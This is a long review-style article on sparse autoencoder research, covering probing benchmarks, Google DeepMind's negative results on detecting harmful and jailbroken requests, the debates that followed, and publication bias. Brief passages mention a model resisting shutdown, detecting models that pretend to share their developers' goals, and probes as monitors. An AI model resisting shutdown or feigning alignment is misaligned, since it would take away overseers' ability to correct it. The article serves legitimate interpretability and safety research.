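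However, the three methods had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. It seems to respond to odd phrasing as well as bad grammar. One of its top five supposed errors was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but correct English.

Examining the best single latent for each dataset revealed more flaws. On three datasets about news topics, one latent scored about 0.99, but apparently by detecting the length of the texts. The descriptions of latents were also sometimes wrong. The latent that best recognised places in Italy, which scored 0.989, was described as firing on the names of researchers and scientific authors.

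The baselines could match the main discoveries, but only with more work and after they had been found with the SAE. Subhash and Josh said that Neuronpedia's ready-made descriptions made the job considerably easier. They also thought that Nanda's check would fail if the accidental clue were only the second or third most important thing a probe relied on, since an ordinary probe combines everything it relies on into one direction, while an SAE separates the parts. They considered this kind of investigation the best remaining case for SAEs, and suggested a benchmark in which researchers have to do a lot of it in a short time.

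### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Demian Till, replying to the *Takeaways* post, imagined an ideal SAE that has found every feature the model represents at a layer, with a clear meaning for each latent and perfect reconstruction. Such an SAE would be extremely valuable for understanding how the model works, but Till doubted that it would do well in this study.

One reason was that the model may have no feature for the concept. It seems unlikely that Gemma 2 9B has a feature for whether the second half of a text follows from the first. An ordinary probe can still make a fair guess by combining many weak clues, but an SAE probe with 16 or 128 latents has fewer to combine. Another reason was that a complicated concept might be made up of more simple features than k allows. Scores on almost every dataset kept rising as k increased, which lends this some support.

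Till concluded that the study should change the minds of people planning to use SAEs for probing with scarce data, but shouldn't much sway those who want SAEs for discovering unknown mechanisms. Kantamneni and colleagues had conceded part of this in the paper. They called probing a better measure than reconstruction error but "ultimately still a proxy metric", and said that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggested repeating the test on models trained to play board games, where researchers know the true features.

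The argument is a better defense of an ideal SAE than of the SAEs in the study. "Living room" is a simple concept, and the SAE had a latent that seemed to match it. The latent failed because it covered only one language, a defect an ideal SAE wouldn't have.

In a reply to Subhash and Josh's post, Nanda agreed that the results weren't very important for anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovering features without labels, but he had hoped for more from SAEs. He wrote that the results were consistent with SAEs faithfully capturing the model's own concepts instead of the ones people care about, but that this would make SAEs much less useful for practical tasks. He wanted someone to find a downstream task that depends on understanding a model's mechanisms and test SAEs on it.

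Till also objected to the team's use of layer 20 for every dataset, a complaint that applied even to SAEs meant only for probing. The team had chosen that layer because the baselines did best there on average. But a model might represent a concept with a few clear features at some other layer and leave only faint traces of it by layer 20. That would hurt an SAE probe more than an ordinary one, which can combine the traces. Till suggested adding every method to the quiver at a range of layers. Nanda said he would be surprised if this made a big difference, but he agreed that the fixed layer somewhat favoured ordinary probes and called it a "fair point".

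## Google DeepMind's negative results and change of priorities, March 2025

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a single task, recognising harmful requests to a chatbot, while Kantamneni and Engels were testing them on 113 datasets. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in a forum post that an ordinary linear probe did the task almost perfectly and that probes built on SAEs did worse. They also announced that the team, which had released *Gemma Scope* seven months earlier, was pausing its research on improving SAEs.

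### Why the team chose harmful requests

The team had put much of its effort into SAEs without knowing how well they worked. SAEs clearly found far more structure in a model than chance would produce. But when the researchers typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia and looked at which latents fired, the latents didn't seem to have clear explanations.

Some researchers hoped that latents would turn out to be the model's own true concepts. Smith and colleagues thought current SAEs were far from this, and they weren't sure that such concepts exist. They hoped, more modestly, that an SAE might give an imperfect understanding that was still good enough for important jobs, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with such ambitious jobs, they should already make something new possible.

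So the team looked for a task that had an objective measure of success, mattered to people outside interpretability, and might give an SAE an edge. Even if the SAE only came close to a well-made baseline, but worked in a different way, the team would have taken that as a sign that the technique was worth refining.

Like Kantamneni and Engels, the team hoped that a probe restricted to a few latents would do better on unfamiliar data than a dense linear probe, which uses every number in the activation. They expected the restricted probe to rely on the main concepts, such as danger or violence, while the dense probe would also pick up accidental clues from the training set.

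### How the experiment worked

The model was Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. A probe classified each prompt by whether the user was asking for something harmful. The label depended on the request, not the model's answer, so a harmful request was labeled harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

For training, the team took harmful requests from the HarmBench safety test and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the two classes harder to tell apart, it added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and turned some harmful-looking text into innocent prompts by changing the task, for example by asking only for a word count. The OOD set came from other sources, including a collection of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake. It also included jailbreaks and innocent tasks that didn't appear in training. Where the jailbreaks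 differed in strength, the team used the weaker ones for training to make the OOD test harder. This gave 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples.

The team read the activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole prompt worked slightly better than reading only the token that closes the user's turn. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had found a larger benefit from this pooling on biology prompts. Smith and colleagues guessed that Gemma gathers information about a request's harmfulness at the closing token, which would leave little to gain from the other tokens.

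The SAE probes used either one latent or k latents, with k from 2 to 50. The team tried two methods of choosing the k latents, which gave similar results. One was the same ranking as in SAEBench. The other was to train a classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then retrain it without the penalty on the remaining latents.

### What the probes scored

The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data, where it misranked about one in a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

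Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set, although the best one sometimes came close to the linear probe on OOD data. SAE probes using 5 or more latents closed most of the gap to the linear probe, though a small gap usually remained. With about 20 latents, they could fit the training set and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the OOD set. The team had predicted the opposite, that the sparse probes would still work on unfamiliar prompts and the dense one would not.

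The team suspected that its SAEs were at fault. The *Gemma Scope* SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary web text formatted as user messages, with none of the model's own replies. So the team trained new SAEs entirely on chat data, and also finetuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, and finetuning closed roughly half of the gap to the linear probe.

Further variations made no significant difference. Smith and colleagues tried resetting some latents before finetuning, to free them to learn chat-specific concepts, and adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE's data. They found it curious that so little mattered, and thought the experiment might be too noisy to reveal real differences between the SAEs.

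The team also trained a dense linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, to see whether the SAE had preserved the information the ordinary probe was using. The table shows how much lower this probe's AUROC was than that of a probe trained on the real activations.

| SAE | Training data | Test data of the same kind | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
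| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data the loss is negligible. On OOD data, the score drops by 0.048, from about 0.999 to 0.951, so the probe ranks about one pair in 20 the wrong way round instead of one in a thousand. This is the experiment's clearest evidence against the SAEs, because a probe on the reconstruction can use every latent, so the limit on k can't explain its errors. The SAE had discarded information that the linear probe used on unfamiliar prompts.

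Finetuning recovered only about a fifth of this loss but closed about half of the gap for the sparse probes. It probably helped mainly by concentrating the concept in fewer latents, and less by preserving more of the information.

### How strong the result is

The linear probe scored so well on this data that an SAE could at best match it. The experiment could therefore reveal a weakness in SAEs but not an advantage over the probe. Smith and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method could recognise something as complex as harmful intent, and suggested that developers could use linear probes to monitor their most capable models at little cost.

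The SAE also helped improve the linear probe it was being compared with. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them. Without this cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same accidental clues and done worse on the OOD set. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs. They thought they could plausibly have found the faults without SAEs given more time, since Kantamneni and Engels had done so with an ordinary probe.

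These faults are in the dataset, so finding them doesn't require an SAE for the model that will use the data. A team could look for them with an SAE for Gemma before training a probe on a much larger model.

The result also applies only to detection. One reader, who had compared similar methods in the 2023 MATS programme, replied that linear probes classify well but their directions don't work for steering. AxBench had found much the same, with linear probes scoring even lower than SAEs on steering.

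Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the poor OOD scores. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle with a small k. If it does, the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. Or the SAE's latents for the accidental clues may be just as good as its latents for the real ones, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not favor the real ones. They guessed that the cause was a mixture of these. The reconstruction test supports the idea that the SAE was missing something. Better SAE training might fix that, but it would not change how the model represents harmful intent.

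In retrospect, the team was much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on out-of-distribution data, so the result is weaker evidence that these particular SAEs were bad. The SAEs still did worse than the probe, which matters to anyone who wanted to use an SAE to detect harmful requests.

### What had come out before the post

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They combined them with negative results on other tasks. They also mentioned that Apollo Research had very recently tested SAE probes for detecting deceptive behaviour and found that linear probes did better. The main comparisons with other methods appeared in this order:

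| Date | Study | Task | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Farrell and colleagues | Unlearning | Removed about as much knowledge as finetuning, with more damage to unrelated answers |
| Autumn 2024 | Bricken, Marcus and colleagues | Detecting harmful biology prompts | Slight advantage in some conditions |
| December 2024 | Karvonen and Tilde Research | Avoiding regular expressions | Beat the baselines tried |
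| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues (AxBench) | Steering and concept detection | Far behind prompting |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and Engels (2025) | Probing on 113 datasets | No average gain |
| Early 2025 | Apollo Research | Detecting deception | Worse than linear probes |
| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues | Detecting harmful requests | Worse than linear probes |
| April 2025 | Mueller and colleagues (MIB) | Finding causal variables | No better than neurons |

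By the time of the post, SAEs had produced disappointing results in unlearning, steering and probing. Hardly anyone had published a negative result before October 2024, and the team changed course about five months later. MIB came out too late to have influenced the decision.

Smith and colleagues described the other studies as "parallel external work", but most of them weren't fully external. Conmy co-authored the unlearning paper, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan had worked on the 113-dataset study. Of the three negative studies the team named when giving its reasons, only AxBench came entirely from other people. The three are therefore less independent as evidence than studies from three unconnected groups would have been, though this doesn't make the other two wrong, and the researchers behind those two had wanted SAEs to win.

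The team based its argument on the overall pattern of results, conceding that no single failure meant much because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. It reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, researchers shouldn't have had such trouble finding tasks where SAEs beat baselines. Most of the successes with clear comparisons were in somewhat niche or contrived settings, such as the regular expressions, a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily. The team did see some "signs of life" elsewhere, in removing concepts from image generators, auditing models and suggesting hypotheses about labelled collections of text.

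The strength of this argument depends on how widely people had searched. Most of the studies published by March 2025, including part of AxBench, tested how well SAEs classify text when labels are available, which is what linear probes do best. The argument is stronger against the idea that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability, because a technique that transformative should have been useful even on somewhat badly chosen tasks. Smith and colleagues thought this idea was the best justification for the field's large investment in SAEs.

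They also had reasons that didn't depend on any task. Latents suffered from absorption, and their weak activations often seemed meaningless. Latents also had poor sensitivity, meaning they could fail to activate on text that matched their description.

### What the team stopped and what it kept

The team said it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs. It said it would keep SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring mysterious failures in models, and might return to SAE research if it found a particularly promising direction or if others solved some of the main problems.

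The team was also continuing its interpretability research. It planned to work on model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what changed. It also planned to interpret models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive, and "thinking models", which write out long reasoning before they answer.

Smith and colleagues speculated that the rest of the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They also doubted that related methods such as transcoders and crosscoders would make a major difference soon. They still considered future work on SAEs valuable if it focused "much less on hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs". Hill-climbing means making repeated small changes to raise a score, which is how researchers had produced many of the new SAE designs of 2024.

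People at the laboratories already knew that the score could mislead them. In April 2024, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Update on how we train SAEs* changes they had made purely to lower the training loss, and admitted that the work "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective". Two months later, Cunningham and Conerly, also at Anthropic, recalled that one new penalty had improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction but produced significantly less interpretable latents. The Google DeepMind team went further and told other researchers to largely stop competing to improve this trade-off.

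The team instead recommended choosing a known fault in SAEs, working out why it happens, changing the training to fix it, and checking that it has become less common. Its example was Matryoshka SAEs, where a fairly small change to the loss had greatly reduced absorption. The team also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with much less computing power, or for other methods with similar effects. A researcher who wants a useful tool, and doesn't expect to find the model's true concepts, may be happy with a somewhat worse SAE that takes a fraction of the computing power to train.

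Readers outside the field often conflated the decision with the experiment. *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post, quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, describing SAE research as "the field that DeepMind recently deprioritized" after disappointing results. He gave the harmful-intent task as his example. One team within Google DeepMind made the decision, which concerned one kind of SAE research and was based on more than that task.

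### A fault in the autointerp average

The same post included a correction to autointerp, the main early metric for what latents mean. Researchers usually gave every latent equal weight when averaging the scores. Callum McDougall, a team member, pointed out that this hides the latents that fire most often, which are frequently the least interpretable.

Suppose an SAE has 990 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9 on autointerp, and 10 that each fire on half of all tokens and score 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) The ordinary average is

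(990 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.89

which looks excellent. But on a typical token, about one of the rare latents is active and five of the common ones are, so most of what a researcher sees is uninterpretable. Weighting each latent by how often it fires gives

(990 × 0.001 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5 × 0.1) / (990 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.5) = 0.23

When the team compared several designs, the ordinary average showed no clear pattern, but the weighted average showed that nearly all SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose.

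L0 has the same blind spot. It is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so ten latents that fire half the time add as much to it as 5,000 latents that fire 0.1% of the time. In both cases the total is 5. The team tried adding a term to the JumpReLU penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency p:

penalty = sum over latents of (p + p²/p₀)

With p₀ set to 0.1, the total penalty is now 30 for the ten common latents and about 5.05 for the 5,000 rare ones. SAEs trained with this penalty had almost no very common latents, and their reconstructions were only slightly worse.

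The researchers didn't know whether this was an improvement. The new penalty might just split a common, uninterpretable latent into several rarer, equally uninterpretable ones. One reader suggested that the common latents might be real features that nobody had learned to interpret. A team member replied that it was quite plausible something like this was going wrong, and that they would probably have checked further if they were continuing with SAE work. The team also hadn't tested the new SAEs on steering or probing.

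### Does sparse probing test SAEs at all?

The post started an argument on X, which Marks copied to the forum. Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, was puzzled by the decision. He cared about SAEs as one way of building models that interpret other models, and wasn't attached to the details of the method. He was excited about unsupervised learning, which he called "the only way to actually learn something new".

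Nanda answered that people had originally hoped for more than this from SAEs. They had wanted SAEs to find concepts nobody was looking for, but also to represent each concept crisply and break an activation down completely. He still considered the first goal promising, though less impressive by itself, and said the team had tested the other two. A complete and crisp set of concepts should have done better on the harmful-intent task.

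Marks disagreed that the task tested those hopes. Even if an SAE perfectly broke activations down into concepts people understand, he thought a probe on a few of its latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiment instead tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. That might have been true, but it isn't specific to SAEs or even neural networks, and he found the arguments for it fairly weak. He was grateful for the experiments but thought they showed a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where there had been little reason to expect it to help.

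Marks is right about the sparse probes. Suppose that harmful intent depends on 200 concepts and that a perfect SAE has a latent for each. A probe with 20 latents could still do worse than a dense probe that combines all 200. Till had made a similar point about the 113-dataset study, and Smith and colleagues had partly conceded it in their own post. But the objection doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstruction, which could use every latent and still did worse on unfamiliar prompts. A perfect SAE wouldn't have lost that information, so this test did measure whether the SAE was complete. The SAE fell short, though by much less than "useless" would suggest.

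Nanda wrote that he would have been happy with an SAE that came close, but that a large gap meant it hadn't found the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". He considered either one a problem because people care about detecting harmful intent. This is a reasonable standard for a practical tool, but we can't use it to determine whether the SAE misdescribed the model. If the model has no single concept of harmful intent, an SAE without a latent for it is correct.

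Another reader suggested that the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful" intent, that almost always agrees with the human label. An SAE that faithfully captured that concept would make slightly wrong predictions about the human label, even though people who want to understand the model should care about the model's version. The reader proposed using SAEs to predict the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. That would be a fairer test of understanding, but the team had deliberately avoided it by labelling prompts according to the user's intent and ignoring refusals. The idea of a separate model concept is less convincing here because the linear probe's near-perfect OOD score shows that some direction in the activations matches the human label very closely, whether or not the model treats it as one concept.

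Marks said he would accept an OOD test in which a person reads what the latents respond to and decides which ones the classifier may use, as in SHIFT. Simply forcing a probe to use few latents leaves out the human understanding that is supposed to be the SAE's advantage. Kantamneni and Engels had come close to this test by having a language model rank latents by relevance, with little gain. But the model relied on automatic descriptions, so a careful human reader might do better.

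### Does the failure count against SAEs or all of interpretability?

Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one reason for "such a drastic update," and he admitted it was awkward to announce the whole change of view alongside one of the studies behind it. His team disagreed about how much the experiment should count.

Marks thought some of the other evidence was reasonable too, but that Nanda was drawing the wrong conclusion from parts of it. Poor reconstruction of activations or muddled latents would count against SAEs in particular, but when an ordinary method that involves no interpretation beats an SAE at a task, that mostly shows the task didn't need interpretability. Marks counted linear probes among these ordinary methods when people use them only as classifiers and ignore the direction they learn.

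He found it harder to classify cases in which an SAE first looked impressive and someone then found a good baseline, and he gave three examples. The first was an auditing exercise in which teams looked for a goal hidden in a model, and searching the training data by meaning worked well. He counted this almost entirely against interpretability as a whole, because it showed that understanding training data without looking inside the model was easier than he had realised. In the second, a linear probe exposed the same accidental clues in a dataset as an SAE had. He thought this mostly shifted credit from SAEs to another interpretability technique, since the researchers were examining what the probe had learned. The third was the deletion of gendered words, which had worked as well as his own SHIFT method.

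These distinctions are useful, but both of Marks's conclusions still make SAEs look worse than before to a team comparing them with its other options. The distinctions matter more for what the team does next. If linear probes and text searches beat SAEs because interpretability is less necessary than people thought, then moving to other interpretability projects won't solve the problem. In his reply, Conmy agreed with most of what Marks said. He had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general and had mostly left mechanistic work for evaluations and other uses of model internals. He still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them, even counting new work published that day on cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs.

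### What would be a better task?

On the forum, one of Nanda's colleagues on the project gave a more moderate view of SAEs. He wrote that they are a neat way of making partial sense of activations, but that they belong with clustering and other unsupervised methods and won't reveal a model's "true representational directions". Such methods are useful for a first look and for suggesting hypotheses. They also leave things out and draw boundaries in odd places, so once a researcher has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably test it better. It was still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than techniques that don't need access to the model's activations or don't need extensive training first.

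Marks agreed with most of this and said that he had been treating SAEs as "fancy clustering". The exchange made him realise that many people had expected more and had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan to check a model by going through a complete and accurate list of what it computes. Those people did have a lot to reconsider. Marks had long thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. The team had run its experiment for similar reasons, so much of the dispute was about which task to try.

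Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated, the use McGrath had stressed. He saw most of the value in controlling how a model reaches its answers when no available data can distinguish the right way from the wrong way. He gave SHIFT as his example but conceded that the word-deletion baseline had made him less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder task.

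Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Google DeepMind post, questioned whether such data would be missing in practice. He argued that researchers willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better data, and he didn't expect them to fail often. He is plainly right about professors and nurses, since anyone could find some biographies of male nurses. His argument is weaker for another of Marks's examples, in which a model might learn to tell people what they believe is correct when its developers want it to say what it believes itself. If people label the training data, their labels are wrong wherever their beliefs are wrong, so the two ways of answering look the same, and more labels from the same people won't separate them. But nobody had yet shown that SAEs could solve that problem.

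The argument led Marks to write up his position at greater length, first in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* and then in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. *Principles* argues that standard machine learning is better suited than interpretability to problems that people can readily detect from a model's behaviour. Detecting harmful requests is a similar case, because people can usually recognise them by reading them and can label enough examples to train a probe. By this reasoning, the team had chosen a task on which an SAE was likely to do worse than standard methods. Nanda had already agreed that the choice of tasks "could be substantially better" and asked for suggestions. He also said that he was most excited about using SAEs to debug and understand models.

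Neither side wanted to go back to judging SAEs by sparsity and reconstruction. Nanda's colleague wrote that researchers should try strong baselines on any new project, and get excited only when interpretability reveals something the baselines can't. Marks had been asking for much the same since his talk in August 2024. By early 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* was citing the Google DeepMind post and AxBench as evidence that SAEs might not be recovering meaningful concepts. That is a stronger reading than the harmful-intent experiment alone can support.

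## Who did the work and how negative results came to be published

A few studies changed how researchers judged SAEs, and many of the same people worked on them. The table covers the main comparisons and benchmarks up to March 2025, along with two audits from 2026 that tested the benchmarks' metrics.

| Work | Authors' affiliations | MATS link | Authors in common with other works here |
|---|---|---|---|
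| Farrell and colleagues, October 2024 | Two MATS fellows; Google DeepMind | Sixth MATS cohort | All three with *SAEBench*; Conmy with the Google DeepMind post |
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench), January 2025 | Stanford; Pr(AI)²R | None known | None |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 | MIT; Google DeepMind | Nanda's group of fellows | Nanda with *SAEBench*; Nanda and Rajamanoharan with the Google DeepMind post |
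| *SAEBench*, March 2025 | Independent researchers; Decode Research; University College London (UCL); Cambridge Consultants; MATS; Anthropic; Google DeepMind | MATS project | Farrell, Lau, Conmy, Nanda, McDougall and Chanin, with four other works |
| Smith and colleagues (the Google DeepMind post), March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Nanda mentors fellows | Nanda, Conmy, McDougall and Rajamanoharan, with three other works |
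| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, February 2026 | AXXX; HSE University; Applied AI Institute; MTUCI | None known | None |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, May 2026 | Decode Research; MATS; UCL | Part of the funding | Chanin with *SAEBench* |

### How closely the authors were connected

The seven works list 46 authors, but only 37 different people. Five of the works are connected by shared authors, either directly or through another work, while AxBench and *Sanity Checks* share no authors with each other or with the rest. As evidence, the seven works therefore come from about three independent groups.

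Neel Nanda co-authored three of the five connected works. He leads the Google DeepMind team that wrote the March 2025 post. Kantamneni and Engels did the probing study in his MATS stream, the group of fellows he mentors. He also supervised *SAEBench* with Sam Marks, by then at Anthropic, and they chose its tests with Karvonen and Rager. Arthur Conmy also co-authored three of the works, including the unlearning study, which Nanda did not co-author. The five works would still be connected without Nanda, though mostly through Conmy and other members of Nanda's team.

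These people often disagreed. Marks argued publicly with Nanda about the harmful-intent experiment just after they had supervised *SAEBench* together. Demian Till, who had helped write *SAEBench*'s absorption metric, objected that even a perfect SAE might do badly in the probing study. David Chanin also worked on that metric, and fourteen months later he advised people to stop using two of the benchmark's other scores.

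A greater concern is that some of them were judging their own inventions. The Matryoshka SAE, which did best on *SAEBench*, has four authors, including Karvonen and Nanda. Their involvement probably doesn't explain its success. Karvonen, Rager and Marks had also helped design P-anneal, which came sixth of seven on reconstruction at low L0, and anyone can rerun the code. Google DeepMind's researchers had the opposite incentive, since they reported in the March post that their own SAEs had done badly. Seven of its eight authors had also written *Gemma Scope*.

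The two outside teams had interests of their own. The Stanford group entered its own method, ReFT-r1, in AxBench. ReFT-r1 uses labelled examples, which SAEs don't need. Six researchers at HSE University and other Russian institutions wrote *Sanity Checks*, and some of them had previously published an SAE design.

Both teams also relied on tools from the connected group. Wu and colleagues tested *Gemma Scope* SAEs using descriptions from Neuronpedia, a site built by *SAEBench* co-author Johnny Lin. The Russian team trained its own SAEs, but with a code library by Marks, Karvonen and Aaron Mueller, and used *SAEBench* for part of the scoring. Six of the seven works used *Gemma Scope* SAEs in at least some of their tests, so an unusual defect in those SAEs could have affected most of the negative results, whoever ran the experiments. The main safeguards are the Russian team's use of its own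 SAEs and the probing study's smaller replication on Llama.

### How MATS works

In its call for applicants, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, the nonprofit MATS reports 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years, and more than 150 papers. Many of the mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the UK AI Security Institute. In the same call, MATS offered each fellow in the twelve-week programme a $15,000 stipend, housing, a research manager and $12,000 for computing.

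Most fellows run their own project, which they usually define with their mentor in the early weeks. According to MATS, they write a research plan, revise it as results come in, and present a poster at a symposium. They can then apply for a six- to twelve-month extension, for which MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists a recent acceptance rate of roughly 80%.

Nanda's stream has an extra stage, an online exploration phase. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* (2025), applicants first spend 12 to 20 hours on a research task and write up their findings. About 32 of them join the exploration phase, which is paid and lasts five weeks, and about eight go on to the twelve weeks in Berkeley. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda wrote that in one round he had helped eight to ten people who did only the exploration phase turn their short projects into papers. The probing study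 by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also began as a short project, a two-week sprint. Both lead authors describe it as work from Nanda's stream, although MATS's page for the paper lists only Engels as a fellow. MATS's page for *SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, lists its two leaders and Chanin as fellows.

Comparing SAEs with baselines suits a project of this length. The SAEs were free to download after August 2024, many labelled datasets were public, and a linear probe takes little computing. Even training new SAEs was affordable if the model was small. In *Sanity Checks*, each one took about 12 hours on a single data-centre graphics card. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $24 per SAE, so a fellow's computing budget would pay for about 500. The comparison also gives a fellow something to report whether or not the SAEs beat the baselines, whereas twelve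 weeks spent inventing a new method may produce nothing.

A newcomer is less likely to know which simple methods to try, and a mentor can suggest them. Nanda suggested the check that let an ordinary probe find the punctuation flaw in the ChatGPT dataset. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that researchers should start with "the simplest, dumbest technique" and try something more elaborate only if it fails. His team had recently looked into why a model sometimes resisted being shut down. A colleague read the model's written reasoning, saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and confirmed this by rewording the prompt. The team then ended the project without using any interpretability tools.

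A twelve-week project is long enough for a task that comes with labels and an automatic score, but may not be long enough to find out whether SAEs help a person discover something unexpected in a model. This may be partly why researchers picked the kind of task that Marks complained about.

The format also gives mentors a lot of influence over what people study. By summer 2026, MATS was telling applicants that Nanda takes "a pragmatic approach to interpretability", starting from what still has to go right before very capable AI arrives. Applicants who wanted to spend the program improving sparsity curves would presumably have chosen another mentor.

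### Where the researchers went next

Several of the fellows and their co-authors later joined larger institutions. In April 2025, Kantamneni was a master's student under Max Tegmark at MIT and had a place on a PhD programme at Berkeley, according to *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025), a profile by the Singapore conference SCAI. He later went to Anthropic. Engels joined Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists him second, after Nanda, in the byline of Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote *SAEBench* and whom Nanda had mentored in an earlier cohort, became head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

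These moves came after the studies, so they don't show why anyone ran the studies or reported them as they did. But at least in these cases, criticising SAEs didn't keep people out of laboratories that had invested heavily in them. That is relevant to young researchers, who may worry that publishing a negative result will hurt their prospects.

### Publication bias and the file drawer

Publication bias is the tendency to publish studies that found an effect more often than studies that didn't. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file drawer problem. In the worst case he described, the journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers. Someone who reads only the journals would conclude that the effect is real.

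In the first round of the probing study, SAE probes won on about 16 of 60 datasets. If 60 separate teams had each tried one dataset, and only those whose SAE probe won had written a paper, the field would have had about 16 papers reporting that SAEs beat baselines and none reporting the opposite. Because one team ran all 60 and reported the total, readers could see that SAEs usually lost.

Machine learning has a version of this problem too. In *Position*, an ICML 2024 paper, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues define a negative result as a failure to show that a method predicts significantly better than existing ones on relevant problems. They argue that reviewers use better scores as an easy substitute for judging whether a paper is worth reading. Researchers then avoid risky ideas, and different teams waste money and computing on the same unreported failures. Karl and colleagues admit that reviewers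 had rejected some of their own papers for lacking competitive results.

They think journals and conferences are more willing to publish a negative result when an existing, well-regarded method underperforms than when a new method fails to beat the best existing ones. The SAE results are of the first kind. By early 2025 so many people were working on SAEs that a negative result about them interested many readers, whereas hardly anyone would be interested in a paper about an unknown method that loses to a linear probe.

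A few venues invite negative results. Karl and colleagues mention "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a NeurIPS workshop for unexpected negative results, a similar workshop for language processing, and an online journal that had been largely inactive in recent years. Two years later, *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, still describes negative results as under-published in machine learning.

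*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) points out that authors hold back negative results and journals reject them, and that the two effects are hard to separate. Authors may also never submit because they expect rejection. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) makes this point about students and early-career researchers, who did much of the work on SAEs.

If every failure were published, some would reflect bad execution rather than a flawed method. In the deepfake study, the detector's apparent weakness disappeared when its training was changed. Something similar had happened with Makelov's first SAEs and *SAEBench*'s first ReLU models. *Rethinking Image Processing* argues that a convincing negative result often needs stronger controls than a small improvement does, and that authors should rule out other plausible explanations. The probing study meets that standard better than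 the Google DeepMind post because it covers far more datasets and repeats the main tests on a second model.

### Did SAE research have a file drawer?

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues remarked on the "surprisingly few negative results" for SAEs and cited the two they knew of. One was the unlearning study. In the other, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger found in 2024 that SAE latents were worse than neurons at separating facts about places in GPT-2 Small. Some of the people behind these earliest negative results also worked on the later ones. Geiger co-authored AxBench and MIB, and Farrell and Lau worked on *SAEBench*.

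Negative results were more likely scarce because few people had run this kind of test than because of publication bias. If publication bias were the main cause, there should have been many more published successes than failures, but the probing team could name only three positive results. The published record was somewhat larger than the team's list, since Wu and colleagues cite four other studies in which steering with SAEs involved a trade-off between controlling the model and preserving its abilities.

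One result was nearly lost. In a comment on the post by Smith and colleagues, a researcher recalled that during the 2023 MATS programme their team had compared simple methods for finding a concept's direction. Difference-in-means worked best for both classifying and steering, and it later beat SAEs at both in AxBench. The team posted its findings on the forum but formally published them only as one figure in a paper on another method, representation engineering. In hindsight, the commenter thought the findings might have deserved their own paper.

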